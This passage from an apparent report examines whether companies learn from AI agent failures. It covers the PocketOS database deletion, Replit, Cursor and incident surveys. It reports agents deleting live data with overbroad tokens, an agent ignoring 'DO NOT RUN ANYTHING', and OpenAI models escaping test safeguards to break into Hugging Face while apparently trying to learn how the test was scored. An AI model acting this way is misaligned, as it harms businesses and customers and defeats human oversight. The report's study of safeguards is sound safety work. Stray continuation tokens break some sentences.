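An agent had wiped Alexey Grigorev's online course platform. He told Nolan in March that he hoped people would learn from his mistakes and adopt safeguards. Five weeks later, PocketOS lost its production database. This accident resembles Replit's more closely than Amazon's or Meta's does. PocketOS and its cloud provider, Railway, published detailed accounts of it.

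Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* describes how the agent found that some login details in the test copy did not match and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It used a stray token that PocketOS had created to add and remove web domains. Nobody there knew the token could also delete live data. The agent wrote in its "confession" that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy, though such explanations are weak evidence.

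PocketOS makes booking management software for car rental businesses. The deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, and on Saturday morning customers came to collect cars from businesses that had no record of them. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old, so he spent the day helping his clients reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full (Tom's Hardware, 2026), but the rental businesses had already lost most of a weekend. The deletion harmed people who had never used the agent, whereas Lemkin's had mainly disrupted his own project.

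Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane had complained that every Railway token was effectively a master key. Abdelwahab replied that Railway did offer tokens limited to a single project, but admitted that the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave too much access. Both accounts may be accurate, but the limited tokens protect few customers if most don't notice the option.

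Railway also had a safeguard that would have helped, but it covered only volumes that a person deleted through its website. The company waited 48 hours before carrying out those deletions so that the person could undo them, while a command sent by software took effect at once. Abdelwahab wrote that Railway applied the same delay to both after the accident. The company also kept separate backups at another site for disasters, but the deletion made PocketOS's backups look unavailable on the website. Crane therefore believed his data was gone when it was recoverable, much as Lemkin had when Replit's agent told him that a rollback was impossible.

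Crane also criticized Cursor, the company behind the agent. Cursor advertised a planning mode that restricts an agent to reading until the user approves its plan, which is close to the safeguard Lemkin had lacked. In December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in that mode after an agent had deleted files and shut down running programs. The user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING," and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. Cursor therefore had such a feature within five months of the Replit deletion, but it did not work reliably.

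### Comparison with Replit

| Incident | Type of company | Permission involved | Missing safeguard | Would the Replit lesson have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Startup founder using a hosted service | Deleting a live database | Separate test database, enforceable freeze | This was the source of the lesson |
| Amazon, December 2025 | Very large technology company | An engineer's access to a live system, broader than intended | Approval by a second person | Probably |
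| Meta, March 2026 | Very large technology company | Posting on an internal forum | Enforced approval before posting, a check on changes to access | Perhaps, if the reviewer had spotted the bad advice |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Small software company | A token that could delete anything in the account | A limited token, a delay before deletion | Yes, if someone had checked the token |

In the Amazon and PocketOS incidents, the right safeguard already existed but did not cover what the agent did. AWS normally required a second person's approval, and Railway delayed deletions made through its website. Both companies had designed these checks around how people usually work, and the agents bypassed them. A company could know about the Replit failure, confirm that it has an approval rule and a deletion delay, and still have the same accident. It would need to test those protections using the agent's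 own account and tools.

These cases show that some large companies repeated parts of the early failures. They are weaker evidence about typical companies, because Amazon and Meta build their own agents and press their staff to use AI. Kiro's setup was also an outlier, so most of Amazon's teams may have learned the lesson while one missed it.

### Autumn 2026

On 14 October, Örn (2026) reported in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* that the Swedish broadcaster TV4 had postponed its version of the athletic contest The Challenge until the following year. Sources had told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company gave an AI agent access to the server holding the finished season, and that the agent deleted everything a month before the premiere. The loss came to many hundreds of days of work. TV4 confirmed a technical failure but said it knew nothing about AI being involved, so an agent may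 not have caused the loss.

A day later, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* added that the raw footage had survived, so editors could cut the season again. The programme's director blamed a failed backup system. TV4 investigated and attributed the loss to "the human factor", and *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported that the company denied an agent was responsible. If Aftonbladet's sources were right, an established business suffered a more lasting loss than Lemkin did, for much the same reason. But the sources were anonymous, and TV4, which could investigate the loss, denied their account, so the case isn't a confirmed repetition.

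*Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) lists outages in November 2026 that grounded American flights for hours, disrupted banks and cut off Microsoft services for days. Bank executives and National Security Agency sources told Congress that the outages came from updates that organisations rushed out to fix security weaknesses, which AI had made easier to find. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) also attributes some of the outages to faulty patches. AI contributed to these failures, but on this account no agent had misused its permissions. A count of every "AI outage" would therefore include some of the year's largest disruptions, even though they don't show whether companies learned the Replit lesson.

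There is better evidence from that month that companies learn from one another. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) found that several large and mid-sized American banks were restricting their own agents. They were responding to a July 2026 incident in which experimental OpenAI models escaped a test's safeguards and gained access to systems at OpenAI, the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face and other organisations. Several banks then set up teams to examine their own systems.

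Four sources said banks were limiting what internal agents could access. One or two of them said banks were also limiting how long agents could work, keeping passwords and records out of their reach, isolating test environments from live ones, and preparing to keep operating if they had to shut an agent down. The sources were anonymous, and Reuters did not say how many banks were involved. Still, this is a clear example of vicarious learning, because the banks changed their practice and gave another organisation's failure as the reason, whereas the OpenClaw bans had no such stated reason.

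The banks' response gives less support to the idea that companies learn from hobbyists' failures. They were responding to a failure at one of the world's leading AI companies, 12 months after Replit's. Yet the Replit and PocketOS accidents had already shown the need to separate tests from live systems and restrict credentials. Some banks may have ignored those accidents, while others may have already acted on them and been tightening existing controls, since Reuters also says that banks had been cracking down on internal agents before. The difference matters for the hopeful view, but the article doesn't give enough detail to tell which happened.

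### Why the cases do not give a rate

The cases are hard to compare, partly because they became public in different ways. Crane published an account of his accident within two days. Amazon's became widely known about two months after it happened, because employees spoke to a newspaper, and Meta's became known because someone showed its incident report to journalists. AWS reviews its errors internally, but The Stack found that it publishes only about one full post-mortem a year. If nobody at Amazon had talked, the December outage would probably not be in the table above. A company whose employees were more loyal, or of less interest to journalists, might have had the same accident without anyone outside finding out.

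A rate also needs a denominator, in this case the number of agents that could have caused such a loss. The following invented figures show how much can depend on it:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with access to live data | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Failures that become public | 10 | 30 |
| Share of failures that become public | 1 in 10 | 1 in 30 |
| Actual failures | 100 | 900 |
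| Actual failures per 1,000 agents | 10 | 9 |

The risk of an average agent barely changed in this example, but a newspaper reader would see failures triple and conclude that nobody had learned anything. An analyst who knew the number of agents would find 70 per cent fewer public failures per agent and conclude that companies had learned a lot. For real agents, only the count of public failures is available, and it varies depending on who compiles it.

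The most careful count so far comes from Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, for events disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026. This produced 602 candidates. After merging duplicates they had 487 records, each with a source and a quotation that supports it. They also separated realised harm from demonstrations in which a researcher showed that something could go wrong:

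| How the event became public | Records | Records with realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness disclosed so that a supplier could fix it | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The registry's main figure covers 336 records in which a generative AI system, such as a language model, itself took the action. Of these, 81 (24 per cent) involved realised harm. That share depends heavily on how many demonstrations researchers publish, so it does not measure how likely an agent, or an agent's mistake, is to cause harm. If researchers had published another 100 harmless demonstrations, the share would have dropped to 19 per cent without any agent becoming safer.

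The security blog Embrace the Red accounts for 75 of the 336 records. None of those 75 involved realised harm, so leaving them out raises the share that did to 31 per cent. Leaving out the ten most common sources raises it to 40 per cent. Kumar and colleagues cite these shifts as a reason not to treat any of the figures as a failure rate.

The 92 failures without an attacker are the most similar to Replit's. They include agents that ran destructive commands or published things nobody had told them to publish, as well as failures of robots and vehicles. Researchers' tests of agents can miss such failures. In all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a widely used test suite, an attacker has planted an instruction, so an agent could pass every case and still delete a live database while trying to fix a login problem.

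Approval steps may well prevent accidents, but the registry has only two records of them in real use, too few to establish how often. Among all 336 records, realised harm appears in 8 per cent of those where a person had to approve the agent's important actions, and in 54 per cent of those where the agent was fully autonomous. But 23 of the 25 records with an approval step were demonstrations or disclosed weaknesses, which almost never involve harm whatever the level of autonomy. The two from real use both involved harm.

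The information needed to test the Replit lesson is mostly missing. Kumar and colleagues could not establish what level of access the agent's tools had in any of the 487 records. For 390 of them, the sources did not mention how any safeguard had performed. Safeguards that worked are especially hard to find, because if an insurer's agent tries to delete a database and its account lacks permission, it gets an error message and nobody posts about it. Companies applying the Replit lesson could be preventing thousands of losses a month that never appear in the records.

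Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, and they acknowledge that this could have affected what they collected and how they labelled it. One person made the initial labels, and a second reviewer could see those labels while checking them. The paper's repeated warnings not to use its numbers to estimate risk are more credible than the shares it reports, because a company that sells security would benefit from alarming numbers.

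Other collections have similar gaps. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases of damage without an attacker, about twice as many as the registry. Cyera also sells security software. Wang and colleagues took 695 incidents from two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. These incidents involve a much wider range of AI products, including chatbots. The reports rarely documented approval requirements consistently enough for detailed comparison, so the researchers could sort the incidents only into low and high autonomy.

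Wang and colleagues also compared the two collections. One had 20 incidents with "agent" in the title, the other had 16, and six appeared in both. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate the size of an animal population. If the collections were independent samples, there would be about 20 × 16 ÷ 6, or 53, such incidents in total, although the collections together list only 30. But both collections rely on press reports, so a famous incident is likely to appear in both. The estimate of 53 is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, and it does not cover incidents that no journalist heard of.

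Individual entries can also be unreliable. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, lists significant data loss, although it is dated the same day Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* dates the Meta exposure to 18 March, which appears to be the date of the press coverage, since the first report placed the incident a week earlier. Kumar and colleagues classify the Replit deletion as real data loss, although the rollback worked. These discrepancies are serious for a comparison based on four cases, though they would be small in a database of hundreds of entries.

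Incident collections also do not show whether a company fixed the problem. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify responses to incidents from 9,705 entries, using one news article for each. They added a category for avoidance and denial because existing lists of remedies did not include it. They did not check whether organisations carried out the fixes they announced, so they would record a company's promise of peer review the same way whether or not its engineers followed it.

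The law does not fill these gaps. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", such as deaths, serious damage to property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). A thirteen-hour outage of a spending tool would be unlikely to qualify. California's law on the most advanced models also requires reports only in narrow circumstances, mostly involving injury or catastrophic risk. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting reports of near misses involving AI, although other high-risk industries collect them routinely.

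### What a valid test would need

A proper test would follow every company in a chosen group, including those where nothing goes wrong. For each company, researchers would need to know how many agents could change live data, how much those agents did, what permissions they had and which approval steps software enforced. They would also need to use the same definition of failure throughout. Otherwise, researchers could mistake the effect of a new reporting rule for a rise in accidents, or a change of definition for an improvement.

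Voluntary reports would not be enough. Kumar and colleagues point out that NASA's confidential aviation reporting system, a model for many others, cannot be used to estimate how often incidents happen. Automatic logs would miss some failures too. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38 per cent of incidents. A good test would combine logs with staff reports, and it would have to protect companies that disclosed embarrassing results.

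Such a study would also have to be large. Suppose that agents destroy live data at 1 per cent of companies each year, and that adopting the Replit lesson halves this to 0.5 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 4,700 companies that had adopted the lesson and the same number that had not. A study of near misses would need far fewer companies because near misses are more common. If 10 per cent of companies had one each year and the lesson halved that, about 430 companies in each group would be enough.

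Even then, the companies that adopted the lesson might have had fewer accidents anyway because they were already better run. One way to avoid this problem is to study a change that affects careful and careless companies alike, such as the 48-hour delay that Railway applied to every customer at the same time. Railway could count how many deletions agents request, how many customers undo them, and how many customers permanently lose data, then compare those losses before and after the change to measure whether the safeguard works. To find out whether companies learned from PocketOS, researchers would have to look at something Railway's customers chose themselves, such as whether they replaced their old tokens with more limited ones after reading about the accident.

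## What companies report changing in 2026

Surveys may reveal precautions that incident databases miss, such as removing an agent's permission to delete. The clearest survey evidence that companies became more careful during 2026 comes from VentureBeat, a technology news site that ran monthly surveys on AI agents that summer. It asked whether organisations let agents make certain changes to production systems based on automated tests, without human review, or were building systems to allow this within a year. Among respondents at organisations with autonomous agents, the share saying one or the other fell from 75 per cent in July to 56 per cent in August (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20 to 42 per cent.

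The July and August surveys don't show that any particular company changed its policy, because different people answered each month. The July survey covered 108 companies, according to a news briefing by Renascence, and the August survey had 140 respondents. VentureBeat recruited each group separately from readers and panel members who chose to take part. A real increase of this size in companies' desire to keep human approval would greatly strengthen the hopeful view.

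### Was the fall real?

If both groups had been random samples, the fall would be unlikely to be due to chance, and its true size would probably be between 6 and 32 points. But that calculation doesn't allow for differences in who volunteered. Plumb checked one such difference. People with the final say over buying AI made up 44 per cent of respondents in July and 53 per cent in August. Within that group, the share allowing or planning unreviewed changes fell from 88 to 61 per cent. These buyers had been more permissive than other respondents in July, so having more of them in August should have raised the overall figure.

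Other results suggest that the two groups differed in ways nobody checked. Use of OpenAI's own testing tools rose from 31 to 59 per cent in a month, which is very fast for companies to adopt anything and hard to explain by chance. The share reporting that an agent or AI feature had passed internal tests and then failed customers also rose, from 49 to 61 per cent. New failures can explain little of that rise, because the question covered the previous 12 months and the two periods overlapped almost entirely. The rise might be due to chance, or to the August figure counting only organisations that test before release. If the August respondents were already using different tools than the earlier group, they may already have had stricter policies too.

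KPMG found that the share of companies deploying agents rose from 11 per cent in the first quarter of 2025 to 42 per cent in the third, then fell to 26 per cent in the fourth. KPMG said the fall did not match what it saw among leading companies. It sells advice on AI and had a reason to play down bad news, but it is hard to believe that so many companies removed their agents within three months.

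VentureBeat's June survey makes July's figure look unusually high. *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* reports that the survey had 157 respondents at companies with at least 100 employees, and that 66 per cent allowed unreviewed changes or were working towards them. The share was 75 per cent in July and 56 per cent in August. Chance could produce a ten-point fall between June and August in samples of this size. If the June figure includes companies without agents, however, the comparable August figure is 47 per cent, and the fall is too large to put down to chance.

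Companies changed their plans more than their practice. In June, 34 per cent already let agents make some changes without human review and 33 per cent were building towards it, Machine Learning Times reported. In August the figures were 32 and 24 per cent of organisations with agents, or 27 and 20 per cent of all respondents. Dropping a plan to remove human review avoids a new risk, but it doesn't restrict the agents a company already runs. Companies that allowed unreviewed changes in August limited them to particular low-risk agents or changes, which could mean correcting a spelling mistake on a web page.

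### The Hugging Face break-in and other possible causes

Plumb reports that the data do not establish why companies became more cautious, if they did. One possible cause is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, which led some American banks to restrict their agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 700 agents took part and that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

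The timing is consistent with managers changing their minds in August. But if they tightened their controls because of the break-in, they learned from a leading laboratory, as the banks did, rather than from a tail deployer.

There is little direct evidence that the break-in changed what most companies do. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) opens with the break-in, then describes companies limiting what agents can reach. But its main figures come from a report that the technology company Infosys and the research firm HfS published earlier that year. Of the 500 enterprises they studied, only 12 per cent were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data, and almost 60 per cent said their most advanced agents did simple, rule-based tasks. Much of that caution may have come before the break-in.

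In *Hugging Face incident charged up interest in agentic AI, say pros* (Tredger, 2026), technology and security professionals said the incident had changed how people talked about agents but had not reduced their enthusiasm. Khetan Gajjar of the email security company Mimecast warned that without hard limits, agents "will simply keep going until they hit a technical or commercial wall." Lemkin's unenforced freeze had shown much the same a year earlier. The banks are still the best evidence that the break-in changed what companies do.

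VentureBeat's July results suggest that companies whose own agents had failed were not more cautious about cutting human review. Renascence reports that 85 per cent of companies whose agents had failed customers after passing tests were moving to cut it, compared with 75 per cent of all companies with agents. The failures may not have caused this difference, because companies that use agents heavily will tend to have both more failures and more approvals they would like to automate. TheNote.app's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* adds that the growth in complete trust in automated tests came mainly from companies that had not had such a failure. Companies that had one may therefore have trusted the tests less but continued to automate.

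VentureBeat finished its August survey before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his much-discussed call to slow AI development on 12 September, so the call, though a popular explanation, cannot account for the survey's results.

### Restraint in 2026 and before

Another 2026 survey, by the security company Aikido, found that 76 per cent of organisations had stopped, restricted or rolled back AI projects in the past year, rising to 98 per cent among teams that release software several times a day. IT Pro's *Three quarters of firms have halted AI projects* describes this as halting, but the figure would also include a company that had only narrowed one project's access. It covers AI projects in general, so it doesn't show how many involved agents.

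Rolling back an agent can be a sign of care, but it usually also means something has gone wrong. Sinch, a communications platform company, surveyed 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries. University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* reports that 74 per cent of their organisations had withdrawn a customer-facing agent after launch, most often because it exposed customer data. Among organisations with the most mature oversight, the figure was 81 per cent. Their agents may have been no worse, because a company that watches its agents closely will notice more problems and can act on them sooner.

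Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, surveyed 202 technology and security leaders for Cequence Security. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 30 per cent of agent pilots had ended or stalled indefinitely. Security was a major factor in 48.5 per cent of those cases, or about one in seven of all pilots. Many of the abandoned pilots kept their credentials and access to production systems. Cancelling an agent as a precaution can therefore leave behind a stray token like the one at PocketOS.

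The Ponemon Institute surveyed 1,878 IT and security practitioners for OpenText, a software company, and published the results in March. Only 38 per cent said their organisation had adopted agents, even partially. The results partly support Security Management's *From Data Theft to Security Control Doubts*, which concludes that worries about risk are delaying deployment. Asked why they had not adopted agents, 43 per cent cited a lack of proper controls, but 38 per cent cited the difficulty of connecting agents to existing systems, 33 per cent poor data and 32 per cent cost. Those last three obstacles would have slowed companies down even if no early agents had failed.

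Much of this restraint is also older than the failures that might explain it:

- In July 2025, the month of the Replit deletion, a Harvard Business Review survey of 603 business and technology leaders found that 43 per cent trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, as Fortune (2025) reported. A further finding was that 39 per cent kept agents to supervised or non-core work.
- In August 2025, the Harris Poll surveyed more than 800 senior data executives for the AI software company Dataiku. It found that 52 per cent had delayed or blocked agents because of concerns about explaining how they reached their decisions.
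- In December 2025, Apono, a supplier of access controls, surveyed 250 security leaders. According to CIO Influence, 98 per cent said that security and data concerns had already slowed agent projects, added review steps or reduced their scope.

Apono's chief executive told SecurityBrief US that security chiefs were "pressing the brakes." This was a month before the first OpenClaw bans. Apono's survey question could not detect much of a later increase, because the result was already 98 per cent.

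The wording of a survey question can change the answers a lot. In August 2026, the same month as VentureBeat's 56 per cent figure, the cloud company Caylent reported that 98 per cent of enterprise leaders would let agents change production systems on their own if the right safeguards were in place (Millares, 2026, *Enterprise AI Agent Adoption Hinges on Guardrails, Caylent Finds*). Few managers would object to something that already has "the right safeguards". VentureBeat had asked about changes made without one particular safeguard, a human reviewer, so a manager could sensibly say yes to Caylent's question and still say no to VentureBeat's.

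### Intentions and enforcement

Companies expected to use agents much more widely than they were ready to oversee them. GRC Report's *Deloitte Survey Finds Enterprises Charging Ahead With AI Agents* reports that 21 per cent of companies in Deloitte's 2026 *State of AI in the Enterprise* survey had mature oversight of agents. Respondents expected the share of companies using agents to rise from 23 to 74 per cent in two years. For all of those companies to have mature oversight by then, the number with it would have to more than triple.

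Deloitte also surveyed 501 American managers and executives between April and June 2026, all at organisations that were at least piloting agents. In Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), 39 per cent said they were prepared on risk, security and governance, and 70 per cent did not feel they could trust and govern agents. Yet 61 per cent expected most agents to be generally autonomous within four years, with people overseeing them. People who think caution only postpones harm worry about this combination of low trust and expected autonomy. For now, though, the lack of trust seemed to limit what agents did. Only 15 per cent of organisations had large systems of agents working together across departments, and many of these organisations used them for low-risk work.

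Surveys disagree about whether managers put speed ahead of safety. EY (2026) reported in March that 85 per cent of technology leaders put getting products to market ahead of "exhaustive AI vetting", and that 52 per cent of departments' AI projects had no formal approval or oversight. The word "exhaustive" may make the first figure sound worse than it is, since a careful manager could also decide that exhaustive checks weren't worth the delay.

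The research firm Vanson Bourne got a different answer from 3,600 decision-makers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 45 per cent put strong governance, access controls and responsible use among their highest priorities, while 26 per cent named deploying AI as fast as possible. EY surveyed technology companies, but Vanson Bourne also included healthcare, manufacturing, retail and other sectors, so its respondents are probably closer to what this report means by mainstream companies. More than half of them, however, said their AI could act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without human approval. That figure covers chatbots and forecasting software as well as agents.

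The most worrying evidence concerns permissions, which many managers seem to believe they have already dealt with. In EMA's survey, 94 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7 per cent said they gave agents the least access required for the job. Some of the others may have kept their agents safe in another way, but many were probably relying on a policy that nobody enforced or that had a gap like the one in AWS's approval rule.

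After incidents, more organisations prioritised risk management or monitoring than control of permissions. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey that counted unknown agents, 29 per cent named risk management, 28 per cent monitoring and 19 per cent control of permissions, The Paypers reports. When an agent went beyond its intended scope, 38 per cent required human approval, 24 per cent required a record of the action and only 11 per cent blocked it automatically. A record helps a company work out what happened, but the PocketOS deletion happened too fast for anyone to have read one and stopped it.

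### Why incident rates differ so widely

The number of incidents might eventually show whether companies' precautions are working, but surveys published within a few months of each other give very different figures. The low end includes a Harris Poll survey for Dataiku, reported in The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026). At the high end are surveys by ServiceNow, a business software company, reported in Kelly's *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”* (2026), and by AvePoint, a data security supplier, summarised by Enterprise DNA. The Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Token Security, *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), falls between them at 65 per cent, according to TechIntelPro.

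| Sponsor and date of publication | Respondents | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cequence, August 2026 | 202 technology and security leaders | An agent acted outside its intended scope, with measurable impact | 29% |
| Dataiku, September 2026 | 685 chief information officers in eight countries | An agent broke company policy in a way that affected the business or customers | 31% |
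| Token Security, April 2026 | 418 IT and security professionals | An incident involving an agent | 65% |
| Cequence, August 2026 | The same 202 leaders | An agent acted outside its intended scope | 65% |
| ServiceNow, October 2026 | UK firms | An "agentic security incident" in the past year | 88% |
| AvePoint, June 2026 | 750 IT leaders | A security breach related to an agent in the past year | 88.4% |

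Much of the difference comes from how the surveys define an incident. The two Cequence figures come from the same people describing the same agents, but the share falls from 65 to 29 per cent when only incidents with a measurable impact are counted. Even a single organisation can get different results by asking different questions. The Cloud Security Alliance found that 47 per cent had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year in its survey for Zenity, compared with 65 per cent in its survey for Token Security.

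Location also matters, since Dataiku's figure was 53 per cent in the UK and 31 per cent across all eight countries. But ServiceNow got 88 per cent in the UK less than a month after Dataiku's figure appeared, so location can't explain the whole range.

A company with more agents also has more chances for one to go wrong. If each agent independently has a 2 per cent chance of causing an incident in a year, a company with five agents has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one incident. With 100 agents, the chance is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. If that company halved the risk of each agent but doubled their number to 200, its chance of an incident would still be about 87 per cent. A survey that recorded only whether a company had had an incident would not show that each agent had become safer.

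IBM surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives between January and April 2026 and found an average of 54 agent incidents per organisation in the past year, of which 17 per cent were highly severe. That is about nine severe incidents each, though a few organisations with hundreds of incidents could have pulled up the average. Rallies' *IBM Study* also reports that organisations which built controls into their systems had 25 per cent fewer incidents. If careful companies have fewer failures but respond to a larger share of them, this fits with Sinch's finding that the best-governed companies withdraw more agents. The difference could also arise only because companies with better controls used their agents for easier work.

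Survey answers also depend on the respondent's job. Ponemon asked whether organisations had tools or processes to respond to misuse such as prompt injection, and 65 per cent of top executives said yes, compared with 35 per cent of staff and technicians. The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, found a smaller gap when it asked about formal programmes for managing AI risk. According to the Journal of Accountancy, half of leaders said they had one, compared with 36 per cent of practitioners. The SANS Institute calls this "a real perception difference" because both groups answered an identically worded question. But it surveyed only 57 leaders, so their figure could easily be off by 13 points. Chief information officers, the only people in Dataiku's survey, may also never hear about small accidents that engineers fix quickly.

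Nearly all the sponsors sell software or services that companies might buy after reading an alarming number. This may influence which questions they ask and which results they put in the headline, though it doesn't make their figures false. Comparing answers to the same question over time would reduce the problem, but few sponsors have published such comparisons. AvePoint's *The State of AI 2026* includes one, in which the share of organisations reporting a breach related to generative AI rose from 75.1 per cent in 2025 to 89.5 per cent. Companies may have become more careless or simply used AI more.

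### The question nobody asked

None of these surveys included a question about whether another organisation's failure had changed a company's practice, so they can show that managers report being cautious, but not whether Lemkin's, Yue's or anyone else's loss of data helped make them so.

Netskope (2026), a security supplier, came closest to asking whether failures make companies more careful. It surveyed 1,253 security professionals, and 39 per cent said their organisation had had a near miss in which AI unintentionally exposed data. Of the whole sample, 22 per cent had a near miss and made significant changes afterwards, while 17 per cent had one and did not. Netskope's text describes the 17 per cent as a share "of those" with a near miss, but the two groups add up to 39 per cent only if each is a share of everyone surveyed. On that reading, about 44 per cent of organisations with a near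 miss made no significant change.

That would fit Dillon and Tinsley's finding that people tend to treat a lucky escape as a success. Some of the organisations may already have had good controls, and a near miss may have shown that they worked. Still, if so many companies changed little after their own near miss, it would be surprising if most changed much after reading about another company's.

A pollster could ask managers whether they had heard of the Replit deletion or the Hugging Face break-in, which permissions or approval steps they had changed since, and why. The answers would need checking, because a manager may remember a famous accident as the reason for a change that was already under way. A company's access records could at least show when it took away an agent's permission to delete.

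## How lessons reach companies through products and official guidance

A company can benefit from another organisation's failure even if none of its own staff have heard of it. Someone who publishes an app on Replit today gets a live database that the agent cannot change, whether or not they know of Lemkin. Replit heard of the failure, found a cause and changed its product, so its customers didn't have to complete any of the five steps themselves. A survey of those customers would miss this benefit, because they have no lesson to report.

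Regulators and industry bodies can also spread lessons across a whole industry. *No Firm Is an Island*, a paper in *Organization Science*, describes how individual organisations try to learn from a serious failure while bodies that influence all of them draw their own lessons and press them to act. The study examined large airlines around the world between 1981 and 2011 and found that this outside pressure was a major driver of improvement. How active these bodies were and how strongly they monitored airlines influenced how fast the airlines learned.

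Haunschild and Sullivan found that airlines learn from one another's accidents, but regulators may have passed on some of those lessons as instructions. The finding about monitoring suggests that advice achieves less when nobody checks whether companies follow it. Airlines have safety inspectors, and a crash is almost impossible to hide, while most companies' AI agents have no comparable inspector. A supplier, however, can change a product for every customer at once.

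### Replit's separate databases and planning mode

SaaStr reports that within 72 hours of the deletion of Lemkin's live database, Masad announced that Replit would separate test databases from live ones. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the first version of this separation as a beta, or trial release.

Under the separation now described in Replit's help pages, the agent can change the development database, where users build and test, but not the production database. It can read an up-to-date, read-only copy of the production database. When the user publishes a new version of the app, Replit applies any changes in the development database's structure, such as a deleted column, to the production database. It first flags changes that could remove data, lets the user try them on a copy of the live system, and waits for approval.

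This separation blocks what happened to Lemkin, because an agent that runs a destructive command in the middle of a job can now ruin only test data. Publishing can still cause data loss. If the agent has renamed a column, for example, Replit drops the column's data unless the user confirms that it is a rename. Many of Replit's customers know very little about coding and may approve a change they don't understand. The separation also covers only the databases that Replit manages. An app can use another company's database through a saved key, and the agent can check an app's saved keys, so the owner needs to restrict that key separately.

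Some customers waited a long time for the protection. Under Replit's older system, anyone who copied an app also copied its database connection, so the original, the copy and the published versions of both shared one database. Replit shut down these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost 11 months after Lemkin lost his data.

Replit's other main change responded to Lemkin's complaint that he could not enforce a code freeze. According to the software company Tessl, Masad wrote that Replit had heard the complaint "loud and clear" and was working on a planning-only mode. Replit launched the mode on 5 September, seven weeks after the deletion (Replit, 2025). Lemkin's accident probably sped up this feature more than it inspired it, since Tessl also reported that Anthropic had added a planning mode to its coding agent, Claude Code, a month earlier.

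In Replit's plan mode, users can ask questions and draft a list of tasks without the agent modifying any code or data. SaaStr doubted that this would enforce a freeze. A freeze should hold until someone lifts it, but according to Replit's guide to the mode, the agent starts building as soon as the user approves a plan. If the agent builds in the background, its changes normally wait for the user's review, but users can have Replit apply them automatically.

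Replit may since have weakened its planning mode. Another Replit help page says that planning now works "without a separate mode" and that users who want only a plan should tell the agent so explicitly. Replit's *Plan vs. Build Mode*, which appears to be an older version of that page, described a switch between the two modes. The pages contradict each other and have no dates, so it is unclear which one matches the product. If the switch is gone, users must again rely on the agent to follow a chat instruction, as Lemkin did with his freeze, instead of a restriction enforced by software. An agent that ignored the instruction would do less damage than in 2025, though, because it still could not modify the live database.

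### Railway's delay and Snowflake's limit on access

Within a week of the PocketOS accident, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions made by software. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, gave the accident as the reason. The company also began delaying the deletion of backups, according to Abdelwahab. This is some of the clearest evidence that a supplier changed its product because of a particular agent failure.

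Publicity may have mattered as much as the failure itself. On 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost a storage volume to the same kind of command. A Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on the company's support forum, that such deletions were immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. Railway changed this only after Crane's public complaint had spread widely, though two losses in a fortnight might have prompted the change anyway.

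The delay protects data only if someone notices the deletion in time. Railway emails the customer a link for restoring the volume, according to a support reply in *Detached volumes can't be deleted*. But a volume deleted at 5 pm on a Friday would be permanently erased at 5 pm on Sunday, before most offices reopen. The delay also applies only to the deletion of whole volumes, so an agent with the database's own password could still erase the records inside one.

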